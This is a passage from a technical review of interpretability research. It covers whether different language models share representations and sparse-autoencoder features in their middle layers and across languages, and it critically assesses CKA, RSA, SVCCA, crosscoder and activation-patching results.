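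The agreement is also coarse, in that models match less well on close neighbours than on the overall arrangement of sentences. Wu and Khosla devised a version of RSA that gives more weight to pairs of sentences that are close together, because ordinary RSA can miss the difference between near and far pairs. In a simulation, they kept the arrangement inside each cluster of points and moved the clusters around. Ordinary RSA fell to 0.14, while the version restricted to close neighbours stayed at 1. In real models, the local score was the lower one. On 10,000 sentences from the web, ordinary RSA was about 0.53, compared with about 0.31 when restricted to each sentence's 2,000 nearest neighbours and about 0.10 with the nearest 50. These figures are for the second-to-last layer, so they don't rule out closer local agreement in the middle. They are consistent with the information imbalance scores,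 where even a good match can leave a nearest neighbour at rank 500.

A similar arrangement of problems doesn't lead to similar answers either. Usama and Chang sorted their 800 reasoning problems by how many of 14 models solved them. The models' average CKA was 0.897 on problems that at most four models solved and 0.830 on problems that ten or more solved. The two groups are similar in size (201 and 224 problems), so a shortage of inputs can't easily explain the difference. School mathematics was an exception, where CKA was higher on the easy problems. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods, so models that succeed have to work alike.

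For the middle layers, they split the problems for each pair of models by whether the two gave the same answer. CKA was 0.906 where the answers matched and 0.951 where they differed. This comparison is weaker, because the number of problems in each group varies from pair to pair and CKA tends to be higher with fewer inputs. Still, CKA was higher where the answers differed in 83 of the 91 pairs, so it is hard to argue from these numbers that similar middle layers make models reason alike.

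Usama and Chang also split each model at the layer where a probe can first predict success, and the result supports the same conclusion. The average CKA between models was 0.875 before that layer and 0.274 after it. They conclude that models encode a problem similarly and then work on it differently. But the second figure is hard to reconcile with their own score of 0.917 for deep layers. The two analyses group the layers differently, but a gap of that size suggests that the result depends heavily on how one matches the layers after the split.

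The best evidence that a resemblance between models can be functional comes from Zhou and colleagues. They used activation patching, which means replacing a vector inside a running model and observing what changes. The German model was given "The capital of France is" in German, and the English model was given the same sentence in English about another country, such as Japan. They took the English model's vector for "Japan", rotated it into the German model's space, and substituted it for the German model's vector for "France". In 85% of cases, the German model then gave a higher probability to the other country's capital. The figure was 98% when the replacement vector came from the German model itself, and about 50% with random vectors. Across five target languages, the rotated vectors succeeded in 66% to 85% of cases.

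A replacement counts as a success here if it raises the probability of the other capital, even if the model doesn't name that capital. The test is still demanding, because Zhou and colleagues fitted the rotation on whole sentences and never adjusted it for countries or capitals. But the experiment can't single out the middle layers. Replacing the vector at one layer had little effect in a preliminary trial, so they replaced it at every layer from a chosen starting point to the last.

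## Do models share more sparse-autoencoder features in the middle layers?

Scores such as CKA compare whole vectors, so they can show that two layers arrange sentences alike, but not what the layers have in common. SAEs let researchers compare individual features. For example, if two models both have features for months of the year and legal language, researchers can look for those features layer by layer.

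Most of the evidence for a peak in the middle layers is about how shared features are arranged, not how many there are. Two models have many shared features if many features in one model's dictionary have counterparts in the other's. They have a similar arrangement if the features with counterparts point in similar directions relative to each other. Suppose each dictionary has 1,000 features. A measure of arrangement gives a perfect score if only 100 have counterparts but those 100 have the same geometry in both models, and a score near zero if 900 have counterparts but their arrangements in the two models are unrelated.

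### Matching two dictionaries

Lan and colleagues compared Pythia-70m with Pythia-160m, Gemma-1-2B with Gemma-2-2B, and Gemma-2-2B with Gemma-2-9B. They used SAEs that other researchers had trained on the residual stream, with 32,768 features per layer for Pythia and 16,384 for Gemma. They number the layers from 0, so Pythia-70m's six layers are 0 to 5.

Lan and colleagues first paired each feature with the feature in the other model whose activations correlated most with its own, using about 30,000 tokens of web text for Pythia and 22,500 for Gemma. This requires both models to split text into the same tokens, so they only compared models with a common tokenizer.

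Every feature gets a partner this way, even if it has no real counterpart. Lan and colleagues therefore looked at the five tokens on which each feature fired most strongly, and dropped pairs where these included padding, blank space or common punctuation. They were concerned that two features could look like a match because both fire on exclamation marks, when one may respond to names (as in "I am BOB!") and the other to food (as in "that cat ate!").

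They then kept only pairs with at least one top token in common, and in most experiments also dropped pairs whose activations had a correlation below 0.1. They removed many-to-one pairs, in which several features were matched to the same partner. This left between 10% and 30% of the pairs, typically about 20%.

Lan and colleagues used SVCCA and RSA to score the surviving pairs' decoder vectors, which give each feature's direction in the residual stream. They then shuffled the pairing, usually 100 times, and scored each shuffled version. The p-value is the share of shuffled pairings that score at least as high as the real one.

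The filters have a large effect on the score. Lan and colleagues trained two SAEs from different random seeds on a one-layer model of children's stories. Dropping features that fired on full stops and padding raised the SVCCA between them from 0.73 to 0.94, whereas dropping features for seven randomly chosen tokens left it at 0.73. This suggests that punctuation features are harder to match, but it also means that the headline scores come from a part of each dictionary that is easier to match. Shuffling can't correct for this, because it uses the same filtered features and only changes how they are paired.

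### A peak in arrangement

The arrangement of matched features was most similar in the middle layers. Scores were highest between layers 1 to 3 of Pythia-70m and layers 4 to 7 of Pythia-160m. There was also some sign that layers at similar relative depths match, since the last layer of Pythia-70m resembled the later layers of Pythia-160m more than the earlier ones. Comparisons involving layer 0 were never statistically significant, while almost all the others had p-values of 0.01 or less.

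Layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B, which are about 40% and 50% of the way up their models, had an SVCCA of 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairings. Their RSA was only 0.195, though still well above the 0.0004 for random pairings.

One of Lan and colleagues' other comparisons suggests that even very similar models don't score much higher than 0.195 on RSA. They compared Gemma-1-2B with its instruction-tuned version at layer 12. About half the pairs survived the filters and SVCCA was 0.84, but RSA was only 0.25. In a space with thousands of dimensions, most pairs of decoder vectors are probably close to perpendicular, which makes their distances nearly equal and the ranking of those distances noisy.

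Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B had an SVCCA of 0.3 at layer 25 of 32, with 7% of pairs retained. Lan and colleagues say this is comparable to the results for the later layers of the Gemma and Pythia models. The software library they used had an SAE for only one layer of Llama 3, so they couldn't check whether its middle layers scored higher.

### Features for emotions, months and countries

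Lan and colleagues also tested groups of features with related meanings. They used GPT-4 to produce keyword lists for concepts such as time and emotions, then edited the lists by hand. A feature joined a group if one of the group's keywords appeared among the feature's top tokens. The table gives SVCCA for layer 3 of Pythia-70m against layer 5 of Pythia-160m, and for layer 12 of Gemma-1-2B against layer 14 of Gemma-2-2B. "Shuffled" is the average SVCCA after randomly re-pairing the features within a group.

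| Group | Pythia: pairs | SVCCA | Shuffled | Gemma: pairs | SVCCA | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 228 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 228 | 0.46 | 0.06 |
| Calendar | 126 | 0.65 | 0.07 | 105 | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| Nature | 46 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 51 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| Countries | 32 | 0.72 | 0.14 | 21 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| People and roles | 31 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 36 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| Emotions | 24 | 0.83 | 0.15 | 35 | 0.60 | 0.12 |

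Every group scored significantly higher than shuffled pairs except Countries in Gemma (p = 0.07). That group had only 21 pairs, which may explain the result. The high score for Emotions in Pythia is less impressive than it looks. Of the 24 features in Pythia-70m, four fired on "free", which often has nothing to do with emotion, and four on "pain". Several features for the same word probably point in similar directions in both models, which would raise the score.

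A second test compared each group with the same number of randomly selected features, and every group scored higher. But this test is easy to pass because random features mostly have no good counterparts. A harder test, which Lan and colleagues suggest for future work, would compare each group with equally well matched features that have no common theme. Without that test, the results show that the features in these groups are arranged similarly across models, but not that a common theme makes their arrangement more similar than that of other matched features.

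### How many directions the SVCCA score compares

Lan and colleagues must have kept far fewer directions when computing SVCCA than the usual 99% variance threshold would keep. With that threshold, 24 features in a space of 512 dimensions would score near 1 however they were paired, because there are too few features for so many dimensions. But the shuffled score for Emotions in Pythia in the table was 0.15.

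Suppose they kept just one direction from each model. The score would then be the size of a single correlation, and with $n$ randomly paired features its expected value is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi n}}$$

This comes to 0.05 for 228 pairs, 0.07 for 126, 0.12 for 46 and 0.14 for 32, which exactly match the shuffled scores for the four largest Pythia groups. With two directions from each model, the expected score for 228 pairs would be about 0.08. The shuffled scores fit a calculation that uses only one correlation, although Lan and colleagues describe the score as an average of the top correlations.

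If so, the SVCCA of 0.70 between the Gemma models means that each dictionary has one direction along which its features vary most, and that a feature's position along this direction in one dictionary predicts about half the variance ($0.70^2$) in its position along the corresponding direction in the other. The score would not measure similarity along the more than 2,000 remaining directions. This would help explain why SVCCA is so much higher than RSA, which depends on all of them.

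It might also explain why the score can jump when many-to-one pairs are removed, since removing some features can change which direction is the main one. Between layer 2 of Pythia-70m and layer 3 of Pythia-160m, SVCCA was 0.03 with those pairs and 0.35 without them. RSA was also highest in the middle layers, so the middle peak doesn't depend on SVCCA alone.

### Counting the matches

Lan and colleagues also report how many feature pairs remained after filtering for each pair of layers, which is the closest they come to counting shared features. The table shows a selection of these counts. The first number in each layer pair is the layer in the smaller Pythia model or the older Gemma model, and the percentages are shares of the whole dictionary.

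| Models | Layers | Pairs before removing many-to-one | One-to-one pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m and 160m | 1 and 1 | 23,600 | 7,553 (23%) |
| | 2 and 4 | 11,195 | 5,058 (15%) |
| | 3 and 6 | 10,937 | 5,230 (16%) |
| | 4 and 8 | 11,779 | 3,887 (12%) |
| | 5 and 11 | 6,037 | 2,691 (8%) |
| Gemma-1-2B and Gemma-2-2B | 12 and 2 | 8,647 | 3,829 (23%) |
| | 6 and 6 | 4,252 | 3,056 (19%) |
| | 10 and 10 | 6,320 | 4,650 (28%) |
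| | 12 and 14 | 4,214 | 3,553 (22%) |
| | 17 and 22 | 3,338 | 1,883 (11%) |

In Pythia, the number of one-to-one feature pairs is largest between layer 1 of the small model and layer 1 of the large one, and it mostly falls with depth rather than peaking in the middle layers. The second-largest number, 7,017, is between layer 1 of the small model and layer 7 of the large one, which are not at similar depths.

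The Gemma models have the most one-to-one pairs near the middle, between layer 10 of each model. But if many-to-one pairs are included, layer 2 of Gemma-2-2B has the most matches, with 8,926 pairs when compared with layer 6 of Gemma-1-2B. The comparison covers only four layers of Gemma-1-2B, the earliest of which is a third of the way up, so it doesn't measure how many features two early layers would share.

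Two rows of the table show that one pair of layers can have more matching features than another but arrange them less similarly. Layer 12 of Gemma-1-2B has more one-to-one feature pairs with layer 2 of Gemma-2-2B (3,829) than with layer 14 (3,553), but Lan and colleagues report very low similarity for layer 2 and very high similarity for layer 14.

These counts are rough. A feature that fires on one token in 10,000 would fire only about twice in the Gemma sample, too few times to identify its counterpart. A correlation of 0.1 is a weak standard for calling two features the same, and the punctuation filter may remove more real matches at some layers than at others. Still, these are the figures most relevant to the claim that models share more features in their middle layers, and they support it for at most one pair of models.

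### When features fire together but point differently

In *Semantic Convergence*, Son, Rathore and colleagues (2025) repeated the method on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. SVCCA peaked at 0.73 between layer 14 of the smaller model and layer 19 of the larger, and neighbouring pairs of middle layers scored between 0.64 and 0.71. Early layers scored about 0.35, and layer 39 of the larger model, close to its output, averaged 0.37. RSA followed a similar pattern, with a maximum of 0.22 and values below 0.08 near the first and last layers. Including many-to-one pairs lowered the SVCCA peak to 0.69, but it stayed at the same pair of layers.

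This confirms that the peak is repeatable, but it adds little evidence that the peak would appear in other models, because Lan and colleagues had already compared the same two models with the same method.

Son and colleagues found a different profile when they averaged the activation correlation over the matched pairs. This score measures how well the paired features fire on the same tokens and doesn't depend on their directions. Before they filtered out punctuation and the like, the highest average was 0.70, between two late layers, layer 22 of the smaller model and layer 39 of the larger. The middle layers averaged about 0.60. Filtering made a middle block more visible, but the highest correlations were still at the ends, between layer 2 of each model, layer 6 of each model, and the same late pair.

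Two models can have the same features but arrange them differently. Suppose each has features for "cat", "dog", "Paris" and "London", and each feature fires only on its own word. Matching features would then have an activation correlation of 1, even if the two animal features pointed in similar directions in one model, as did the two city features, while all four were at right angles in the other. Early layers might plausibly be like this, since a feature that responds to one token is easy to match between models with the same tokenizer, even if the models relate that token to others differently.

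A high activation correlation therefore doesn't predict a high SVCCA. Lan and colleagues mention that pairs with a mean correlation of about 0.6 may have an SVCCA as low as 0.03. Anyone who defines shared features by when they fire would find them at the ends of these models as well as in the middle. The middle layers stand out more clearly when we compare how features relate to one another.

Son and colleagues also merged concept groups. Merging nature with people gave an SVCCA of 0.63 at layer 10 of both models. Merging countries with people gave only 0.03, less than the 0.13 for shuffled pairs. They suggest that models are unlikely to group countries and people together during training. But the two results are hard to compare because the second used layer 19 of the larger model instead of layer 10. If the score follows only one main direction, it could also be near zero because the two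 models happen to vary most along different directions.

### The same model, another random seed

Two SAEs trained on the same model can learn different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on the sixth feed-forward layer of Pythia-160M. Both had 32,768 features and received the same data in the same order, differing only in their random starting weights.

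They paired the features one to one, choosing the pairing with the highest average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. They did this separately for the encoder and decoder vectors, and counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings with a cosine of at least 0.7. Only 42% of features qualified. Among nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the other eight. For Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features per SAE, two runs shared only 30% of their features.

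Many of the unshared features were still interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Its assigned partner in the other SAE responded to short groups of characters inside longer words, and the two had a cosine similarity of about 0.1. An SAE can therefore find a meaningful feature that another SAE of the same model misses, so a missing counterpart in a different model is weak evidence that the models differ.

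Overlap depends on how the SAE is designed and trained. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with smaller dictionaries, longer training and fewer features allowed to be active at once. Overlap was also higher for SAEs that penalise the total activation than for TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the strongest features and set the rest to zero.

Overlap between seeds also varies with depth, which makes a middle-layer peak in similarity between models harder to interpret. In Pythia-160M, this overlap was nearly constant through the middle layers and lower in the early layers and the last one. If SAEs are less repeatable in those outer layers, a comparison between two models would tend to give lower scores there even if the models were equally similar at every depth.

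In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found a different pattern in GPT-2 and Gemma-2, where features generally became more stable with depth. Some Pythia results did not follow this trend. Instability could therefore explain some of the low scores in early Gemma layers, but it is less likely to explain the drop near the output. This comparison is indirect, because the way stability changes with depth may depend on the SAE's design.

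In their own seed test, Lan and colleagues compared pairs of SAEs trained on the same layer of Pythia-70m with different seeds. SVCCA averaged 0.376, barely more than half the score between the middle layers of two different Gemma models. Similarity was high at the first layer and very low or absent between later layers, so it did not peak in the middle. They attribute the weak results partly to training these SAEs on only 100 million tokens, compared with 8.2 billion for the public Pythia SAEs.

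They also compared one of their own SAEs with the public one for each layer of Pythia-70m. The two were similar at layers 1, 3 and 5 but hardly at all at layers 2 and 4. Both SAEs were trained on the same language model, so the dips must come from the SAEs. Differences between SAEs could also cause similarity to rise or fall when two different models are compared.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope, the public collection for Gemma 2, started from the same random seed. This could make layers of one model, or a model and its instruction-tuned version, look more alike than they would with separate seeds. The effect on comparisons between the 2B and 9B models is less clear, because their vectors differ in length, so the starting weights can't be identical.

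### Shared regions instead of shared features

Lan and colleagues accept that different SAEs often find different features. They hypothesize that parts of the feature space are alike in different models, so that a rotation or similar transformation could map one model's part onto the other's. They call this weak universality, as opposed to strong universality, in which models trained in similar ways develop the same features.

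Two sets of features can look unrelated even when they describe the same region. For example, one SAE might cover a plane in the residual stream with three features pointing at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another with three at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Either set can represent any point in the plane, but the closest features across the two sets are 60 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.5, so none would count as shared under a threshold of 0.7.

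To test whether something like this happens in practice, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 with different seeds. For each feature in one SAE, they calculated the share of the other 95 that contained a feature whose decoder vector had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% in at most 5%. This is more overlap than Paulo and Belrose's 42% might suggest, but the two studies used different models, dictionary sizes and parts of the layer, and Paulo and Belrose also required the encoder vectors to match.

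The unstable features fired less often and had less effect on the model's predictions. Automatic descriptions of them contained the word "substring" 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable features. Stable features more often responded to phrases and grammatical roles. So the dictionary features that change from seed to seed seem to be mostly the less important ones.

The unstable features rarely reappeared individually, but they occupied much the same region in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues found the main directions spanned by one SAE's unstable features, then used them to approximate the unstable features of another. These directions fitted almost as well as the second SAE's own. In a test on artificial data, 80 known features pointed in unrestricted directions and 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly with every seed, but those in the plane reappeared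 only about a quarter of the time.

This makes Lan and colleagues' reply more plausible but doesn't establish it, because all 96 SAEs described the same model and so can't show that two different models have the same regions. Sharing a region would also be much weaker agreement than sharing a plane, because the region is large. GPT-2's unstable features effectively spread over about 60% of the available dimensions, compared with about 80% for the stable ones.

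The method also doesn't match the hypothesis. Lan and colleagues begin by pairing individual features, but in the example of the plane there may be no good pairs. Their counts could therefore miss regions that two models share but divide differently. Comparing more repeatable dictionaries could be one remedy. Gerasimov and colleagues built such dictionaries by pooling features from several runs and keeping those that reappeared most often, with no apparent loss in how well the dictionaries reconstructed GPT-2's vectors.

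Lan and colleagues compared SAEs of the trained Pythia-70m with SAEs of a copy with random weights and found little similarity, with only about 1% of pairs surviving the filters. That comparison doesn't show whether two untrained models would resemble each other, as they did under CKA in Usama and Chang's work. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs with different seeds on a single GPT-2 with random weights, and almost no features were stable. If SAEs can't find the same features twice in one untrained model, they are unlikely to find matching features in two different ones, so architecture alone is a poor explanation for matches between trained models.

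### One dictionary for two models

Researchers can avoid pairing features after the fact by training a single dictionary on both models. Lan and colleagues point to two such designs, universal SAEs and crosscoders. In a crosscoder, each model has its own encoder and decoder, but both use the same list of features. Feature $i$ therefore has a decoder vector $d_i^A$ in one model and $d_i^B$ in the other, and the ratio

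$$\mathcal{R}_i^A = \frac{\lVert d_i^A\rVert}{\lVert d_i^A\rVert + \lVert d_i^B\rVert}$$

shows how far the feature belongs to model A. A value of 0.5 means that it contributes equally to both, and a value of 1 that it belongs to A alone.

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, used the method to compare Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model based on Qwen3-8B. These models have different tokenizers, so one might treat "1989" as a single token while another splits it into "198" and "9". Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore matched the shortest stretches of text that consist of whole tokens in both models, and compared the vectors at the last token of each stretch. This worked for more than 99% of the sample texts they tested, so comparing features does not require a shared tokenizer.

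One experiment suggests that the features they found correspond across model families. The researchers took a direction in Llama that makes its answers more sycophantic and found the shared features closest to it. They then averaged the same features' decoder vectors in Qwen, giving more weight to the closer features. Adding this average to Qwen's vectors made its answers sycophantic in a similar way. No single feature had a cosine above 0.38 with the original direction, so the transfer needed several features that related to each other similarly in both models. Lan and colleagues propose this kind of agreement, but the models they tested have more in common than Llama and Qwen.

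But the experiment can't show how many features the models share. A standard crosscoder is biased towards shared features, because a feature that helps rebuild both models' vectors reduces the training error more than one that helps with only one. Even the 500 features weighted most towards Llama had an average ratio of 0.89, so they still contributed to rebuilding Qwen's vectors. Jiralerspong and Bricken also set the shared portion themselves. They wanted to find differences, so they reserved 5% of the dictionary for each model and left 90% shared.

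One of the features reserved for Qwen controlled whether its answers followed the Chinese Communist Party's positions. A linear map trained directly between the models couldn't transfer the feature's effect to Llama. Jiralerspong and Bricken stress that Llama may still represent the concept in some other way. The Communist Party feature appeared in every run, whatever the random seed, but narrower ones, such as a feature for the political status of Hong Kong, appeared less consistently.

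These crosscoders were trained only on middle layers, so the results show that unrelated models can have corresponding features there, but not whether they have fewer in other layers. A more direct test would be to train standard crosscoders at several depths and count the features with a ratio near 0.5, if their bias toward shared features is equally strong at every depth.

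## Do the middle layers represent the same meaning alike in different languages?

Researchers first saw this pattern in multilingual BERT, a 2018 Google model trained on text in about a hundred languages. Pires and colleagues reported in 2019 that they could match sentences with their translations most accurately using its middle layers. But BERT is an encoder, so their result did not show whether decoders behave the same way.

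### Comparing translations layer by layer

In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested decoders directly with 5,260 English sentences and their professional Chinese translations. They gave both versions of each sentence to four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Llama-2 and Llama-3 learned mostly from English text, Baichuan-2 mostly from Chinese, and BLOOM from a fairly even mix of languages. At each layer, they computed the cosine similarity between the vectors for the two versions' last tokens.

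A high cosine means little on its own, because unrelated sentences can have one too. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98 because they share a large first coordinate, even though their second coordinates have opposite signs. For each layer, Wu and colleagues therefore subtracted the average similarity between sentences that were not translations of each other. Translations were more similar than this baseline, and the difference was largest in the middle layers. The same pattern appeared in BLOOM, so it doesn't depend on one language dominating the training data.

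Wu and colleagues put each sentence into a template that may always end the same way, so using the last token may partly explain the low advantage near the input, as with Usama and Chang's score of zero at the embedding layer. A shared ending can't explain why the advantage shrinks again towards the output, where the model has to predict an English token in one case and a Chinese token in the other.

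### Moving a concept from one prompt to another

Two vectors can be similar without the model using the similarity. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) tested whether the model uses such similarity by means of activation patching. They gave Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, prompts with five examples of words translated from one language to another, followed by a new word to translate. In one prompt (the source), the new word was the German for "book", to be translated into Italian. In another (the target), it was the French for "lemon", to be translated into Chinese.

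The researchers ran the source prompt and recorded the last token's vector at one layer. They then ran the target prompt, replacing its last token's vector at the same layer with the recorded one. They repeated this at every layer for 200 pairs of prompts. The model's answer depended on which layer they used.

| Layer of the replaced vector | Likeliest answer to the target prompt |
|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | "lemon" in Chinese |
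| 12 to 16 | "lemon" in Italian |
| 17 to 31 | "book" in Italian |

Replacing the last token's vector in an early layer changes nothing because later layers can still get the output language and the concept from the rest of the target prompt. From about layer 12, the vector encodes the output language, so replacing it switches the output to Italian. The model has not yet retrieved the word to translate at that point, so it still gets "lemon" from the target prompt. From about layer 16, the vector also encodes the concept.

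Information reaches the last token at these depths, about three eighths and one half of the way up, but translations may be most similar at other depths. The order in which language and concept arrive may also depend on the task. Dumas and colleagues mention parallel work by Fierro and colleagues that found the opposite order when models recalled facts.

Because the language can change while the concept stays the same, the model might represent the two independently. But it might also have a separate vector for "book" in each language and a separate way of translating between each pair of languages. To decide between these explanations, Dumas and colleagues averaged over languages. Suppose the vector for concept $C$ in language $\ell$ is a sum of two independent parts, $z_C + z_\ell$. The average over $k$ languages is then

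$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(z_C + z_{\ell_i}\right) = z_C + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_{\ell_i}$$

Averaging leaves the concept part unchanged. If the model instead had an unrelated vector for "book" in each language, the average would be a mixture that the model probably couldn't translate.

For this test, Dumas and colleagues replaced the vectors at the last token of the word to be translated, at a chosen layer and all later ones. With vectors from a single source prompt, the model gave "book" in Chinese when the replacement began at layer 15 or earlier. The probability of the correct Chinese word rose when they instead averaged the vectors from five source prompts, whose input languages were German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian. Averaging over several prompts with the same pair of languages brought no such gain, so the improvement came from mixing languages. They compare it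 to a majority vote. The German word "Schloss", for instance, can mean a castle or a lock, but its translations in the other languages may show which one is meant.

Some of the gain could come from copying, because Chinese was both the language of the answer and one of the five input languages. The average therefore included a vector for the Chinese word that the model had to produce.

Dumas and colleagues avoided this problem in a second experiment. They put vectors averaged over languages into a prompt that asked for a definition, and scored the definitions by their similarity to those in a multilingual dictionary. When the model wrote in English or French, the average excluded that language. The definitions were still at least as good as those the model wrote when given the word directly, and averaging over languages again helped slightly.

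The averaging result for translation also held in the other models Dumas and colleagues tested, including Llama 2 70B, Mistral 7B and Aya 23 8B, which Cohere trained to be multilingual. But they tested only simple concepts, not words with no close equivalent in other languages, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods.

A similar method can change the tone of a text. Wu and colleagues took the difference between Llama-3's middle-layer vectors for "Good" and "Bad" and added it while the model continued Spanish and Chinese texts. The difference taken from the English words shifted the sentiment of the continuations about as effectively as one taken from the corresponding Spanish or Chinese words.

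### Shared features in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Patching whole vectors shows that something in them works across languages, but not what it is. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for individual features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model that Anthropic released in 2024. Their tool was a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE. An SAE rebuilds the vector that it reads, whereas a transcoder predicts what the feed-forward part of a layer will compute from it. In the cross-layer version, features read from one layer can contribute to the predictions for that layer and all later ones:

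$$z_\ell = \text{ReLU}(x_\ell W^{\ell}_{\text{enc}} + b_\ell), \qquad \hat{m}_{\ell'} = \sum_{\ell \le \ell'} z_\ell W^{\ell\to\ell'}_{\text{dec}} + c_{\ell'}$$

Here $x_\ell$ is the input to the feed-forward part of layer $\ell$, ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, $z_\ell$ is the list of feature activations, and $\hat{m}_{\ell'}$ is the predicted output at layer $\ell'$. The transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features.

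Lindsey and colleagues asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They traced which features led to each answer and grouped them by language or meaning. Of the 27 features in the multilingual groups, 20 were active on all three prompts. Only 10 of the 27 were influential enough to appear in the simplified diagram for every prompt, so the three computations were similar but not identical.

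They then changed one part of the task at a time. In the middle layers, at the last token, they suppressed the features for antonyms and added features for synonyms taken from an English prompt. The model then gave a synonym of "small" in the prompt's language. The added features had to be about four times their natural strength to take effect, but this threshold was similar in all three languages. When they replaced features for small size with features for heat, the model gave the opposite of "hot" in each language. Replacing the features that detect the prompt's language changed the language of the answer and left the rest of the task unchanged.

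The antonym features are in the middle layers, but the size features on the word "small" come early, as do the features that detect the language. Some shared meaning is therefore present well before the middle layers.

To find out how general the sharing is, Lindsey and colleagues ran paragraphs on many topics and their French and Chinese translations through the model. For each layer, they listed the features that were active anywhere in one version ($A$) and in the other ($B$), then computed

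$$\frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

which is the number of features active in both divided by the number active in at least one. If each version activates 100 features and 50 are the same, the score is 50/150, or 0.33. Unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages provided a baseline.

Overlap was low in the first and last layers and higher in the middle. Haiku had more overlap than a smaller model, and the difference was largest for the English-Chinese and French-Chinese pairs, which don't share an alphabet. Larger models may therefore rely less on similar spelling to connect translations. But this comparison covers only two models, and differences in their training or transcoders could also contribute.

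Jermyn and Gurnee (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, found that feature overlap between translations increases with the length of the text. This could be an artifact, since more features may fire in a longer text for reasons unrelated to its meaning. They therefore compared single sentences from English paragraphs and their French translations. The last sentences overlapped more than the first, although they were not longer on average. Among unrelated sentences, the last overlapped less than the first. Both results suggest that the model builds up a fuller representation of the content as it processes the text, although Jermyn and Gurnee present them as preliminary.

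### Counting features by language

In Haiku, overlap was low at both ends of the model. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) found a less symmetric pattern in Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers. They ran text in 15 languages through the model and used public SAEs trained on the output of each layer's feed-forward part, with 131,072 features per layer.

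A feature counted only if, in at least one language, it fired on more than 10% of tokens and in at least 98% of the example texts. It belonged to every language in which it fired at least half as often as in the language where it fired most often. For example, a feature that fires on 30% of Spanish tokens, 20% of Portuguese tokens and 5% of tokens elsewhere would belong to Spanish and Portuguese.

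By this standard, 540 features belonged to a single language, mostly in the middle to late layers. Another 503 were shared by several languages. Those shared by two to eight languages were also mostly in the middle to late layers, while those shared by nine to fifteen were mostly in the early to middle layers.

The features shared by the most languages are already common in the early layers, and features specific to one language or a small group of languages become common from the middle on. The middle layers contain both kinds. This pattern doesn't fit a model that moves from language-specific processing to shared processing and back, because language-specific features should then be common at both ends.

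The filter probably hides many language-specific features in the early layers. A feature that responds only to the French word "maison" fires on far fewer than 10% of French tokens, so the filter excludes it. Only 1,043 features passed, about one in 2,000. The early layers could contain many features for words in particular languages, as the low overlap in Haiku suggests, without any of them being counted.

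The same filter limits what the count can show about meaning. A feature that fires in nearly every text, in nine or more languages, is unlikely to represent a particular concept such as smallness. It may respond to punctuation, position or some general aspect of grammar. Such features still affect the model's predictions. When Andrylie and colleagues suppressed the ones shared by all 15 languages, at the greatest strength they report, perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) rose by 10% to 26% in every language. Suppressing features specific to one language mainly harmed predictions in that language.

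### How the training mix affects sharing

Many models are trained mostly on English text, which might be why they develop shared representations at all. To test this, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained their own models in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*. Four had 12 layers and about 178 million parameters, and were trained on text that was 20%, 50%, 70% or 90% English, with the rest divided equally among German, French, Arabic and Chinese. A fifth was trained on equal amounts of those four languages and no English.

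For each feature of their transcoders, they calculated the share $p_l$ of its active text sequences that were in language $l$, and from these shares an entropy:

$$H = -\sum_{l} p_l \log p_l$$

They scaled the score to run from 0 to 1. With five languages, a feature scores 0 if it fires in only one, 0.43 if it fires equally in two, and 1 if it fires equally in all five. They then averaged the scores in each layer, giving more weight to features that fire more often.

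The average rose from the early to the middle layers and fell towards the output, whatever the share of English. In the model without English, it peaked at layers 5 and 6 of 12. So neither English nor a dominant language is necessary for sharing to peak. These results don't settle whether models with a dominant language use it as an internal language.

The experiments by Harrasse and colleagues don't establish their claim that the peak is a fundamental architectural property, because all five models have the same architecture and showing this would require comparing different ones. The peak was also absent in four-layer models that they trained on translated children's stories, with similar scores in every layer. They suggest that a model needs a minimum size to show the peak, but these smaller models also had different training data.

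The mix of languages in the training data may affect the details. Harrasse and colleagues report that features specific to other languages overlap with English-specific features by about 77% in the model trained on the least English and 84% in the one trained on the most. It is hard to know what this increase means, because the overlap should be close to zero under their definition. At least half of the sequences that activate a language-specific feature must be in that language, so a feature could belong to two languages only if its sequences were split exactly between them.

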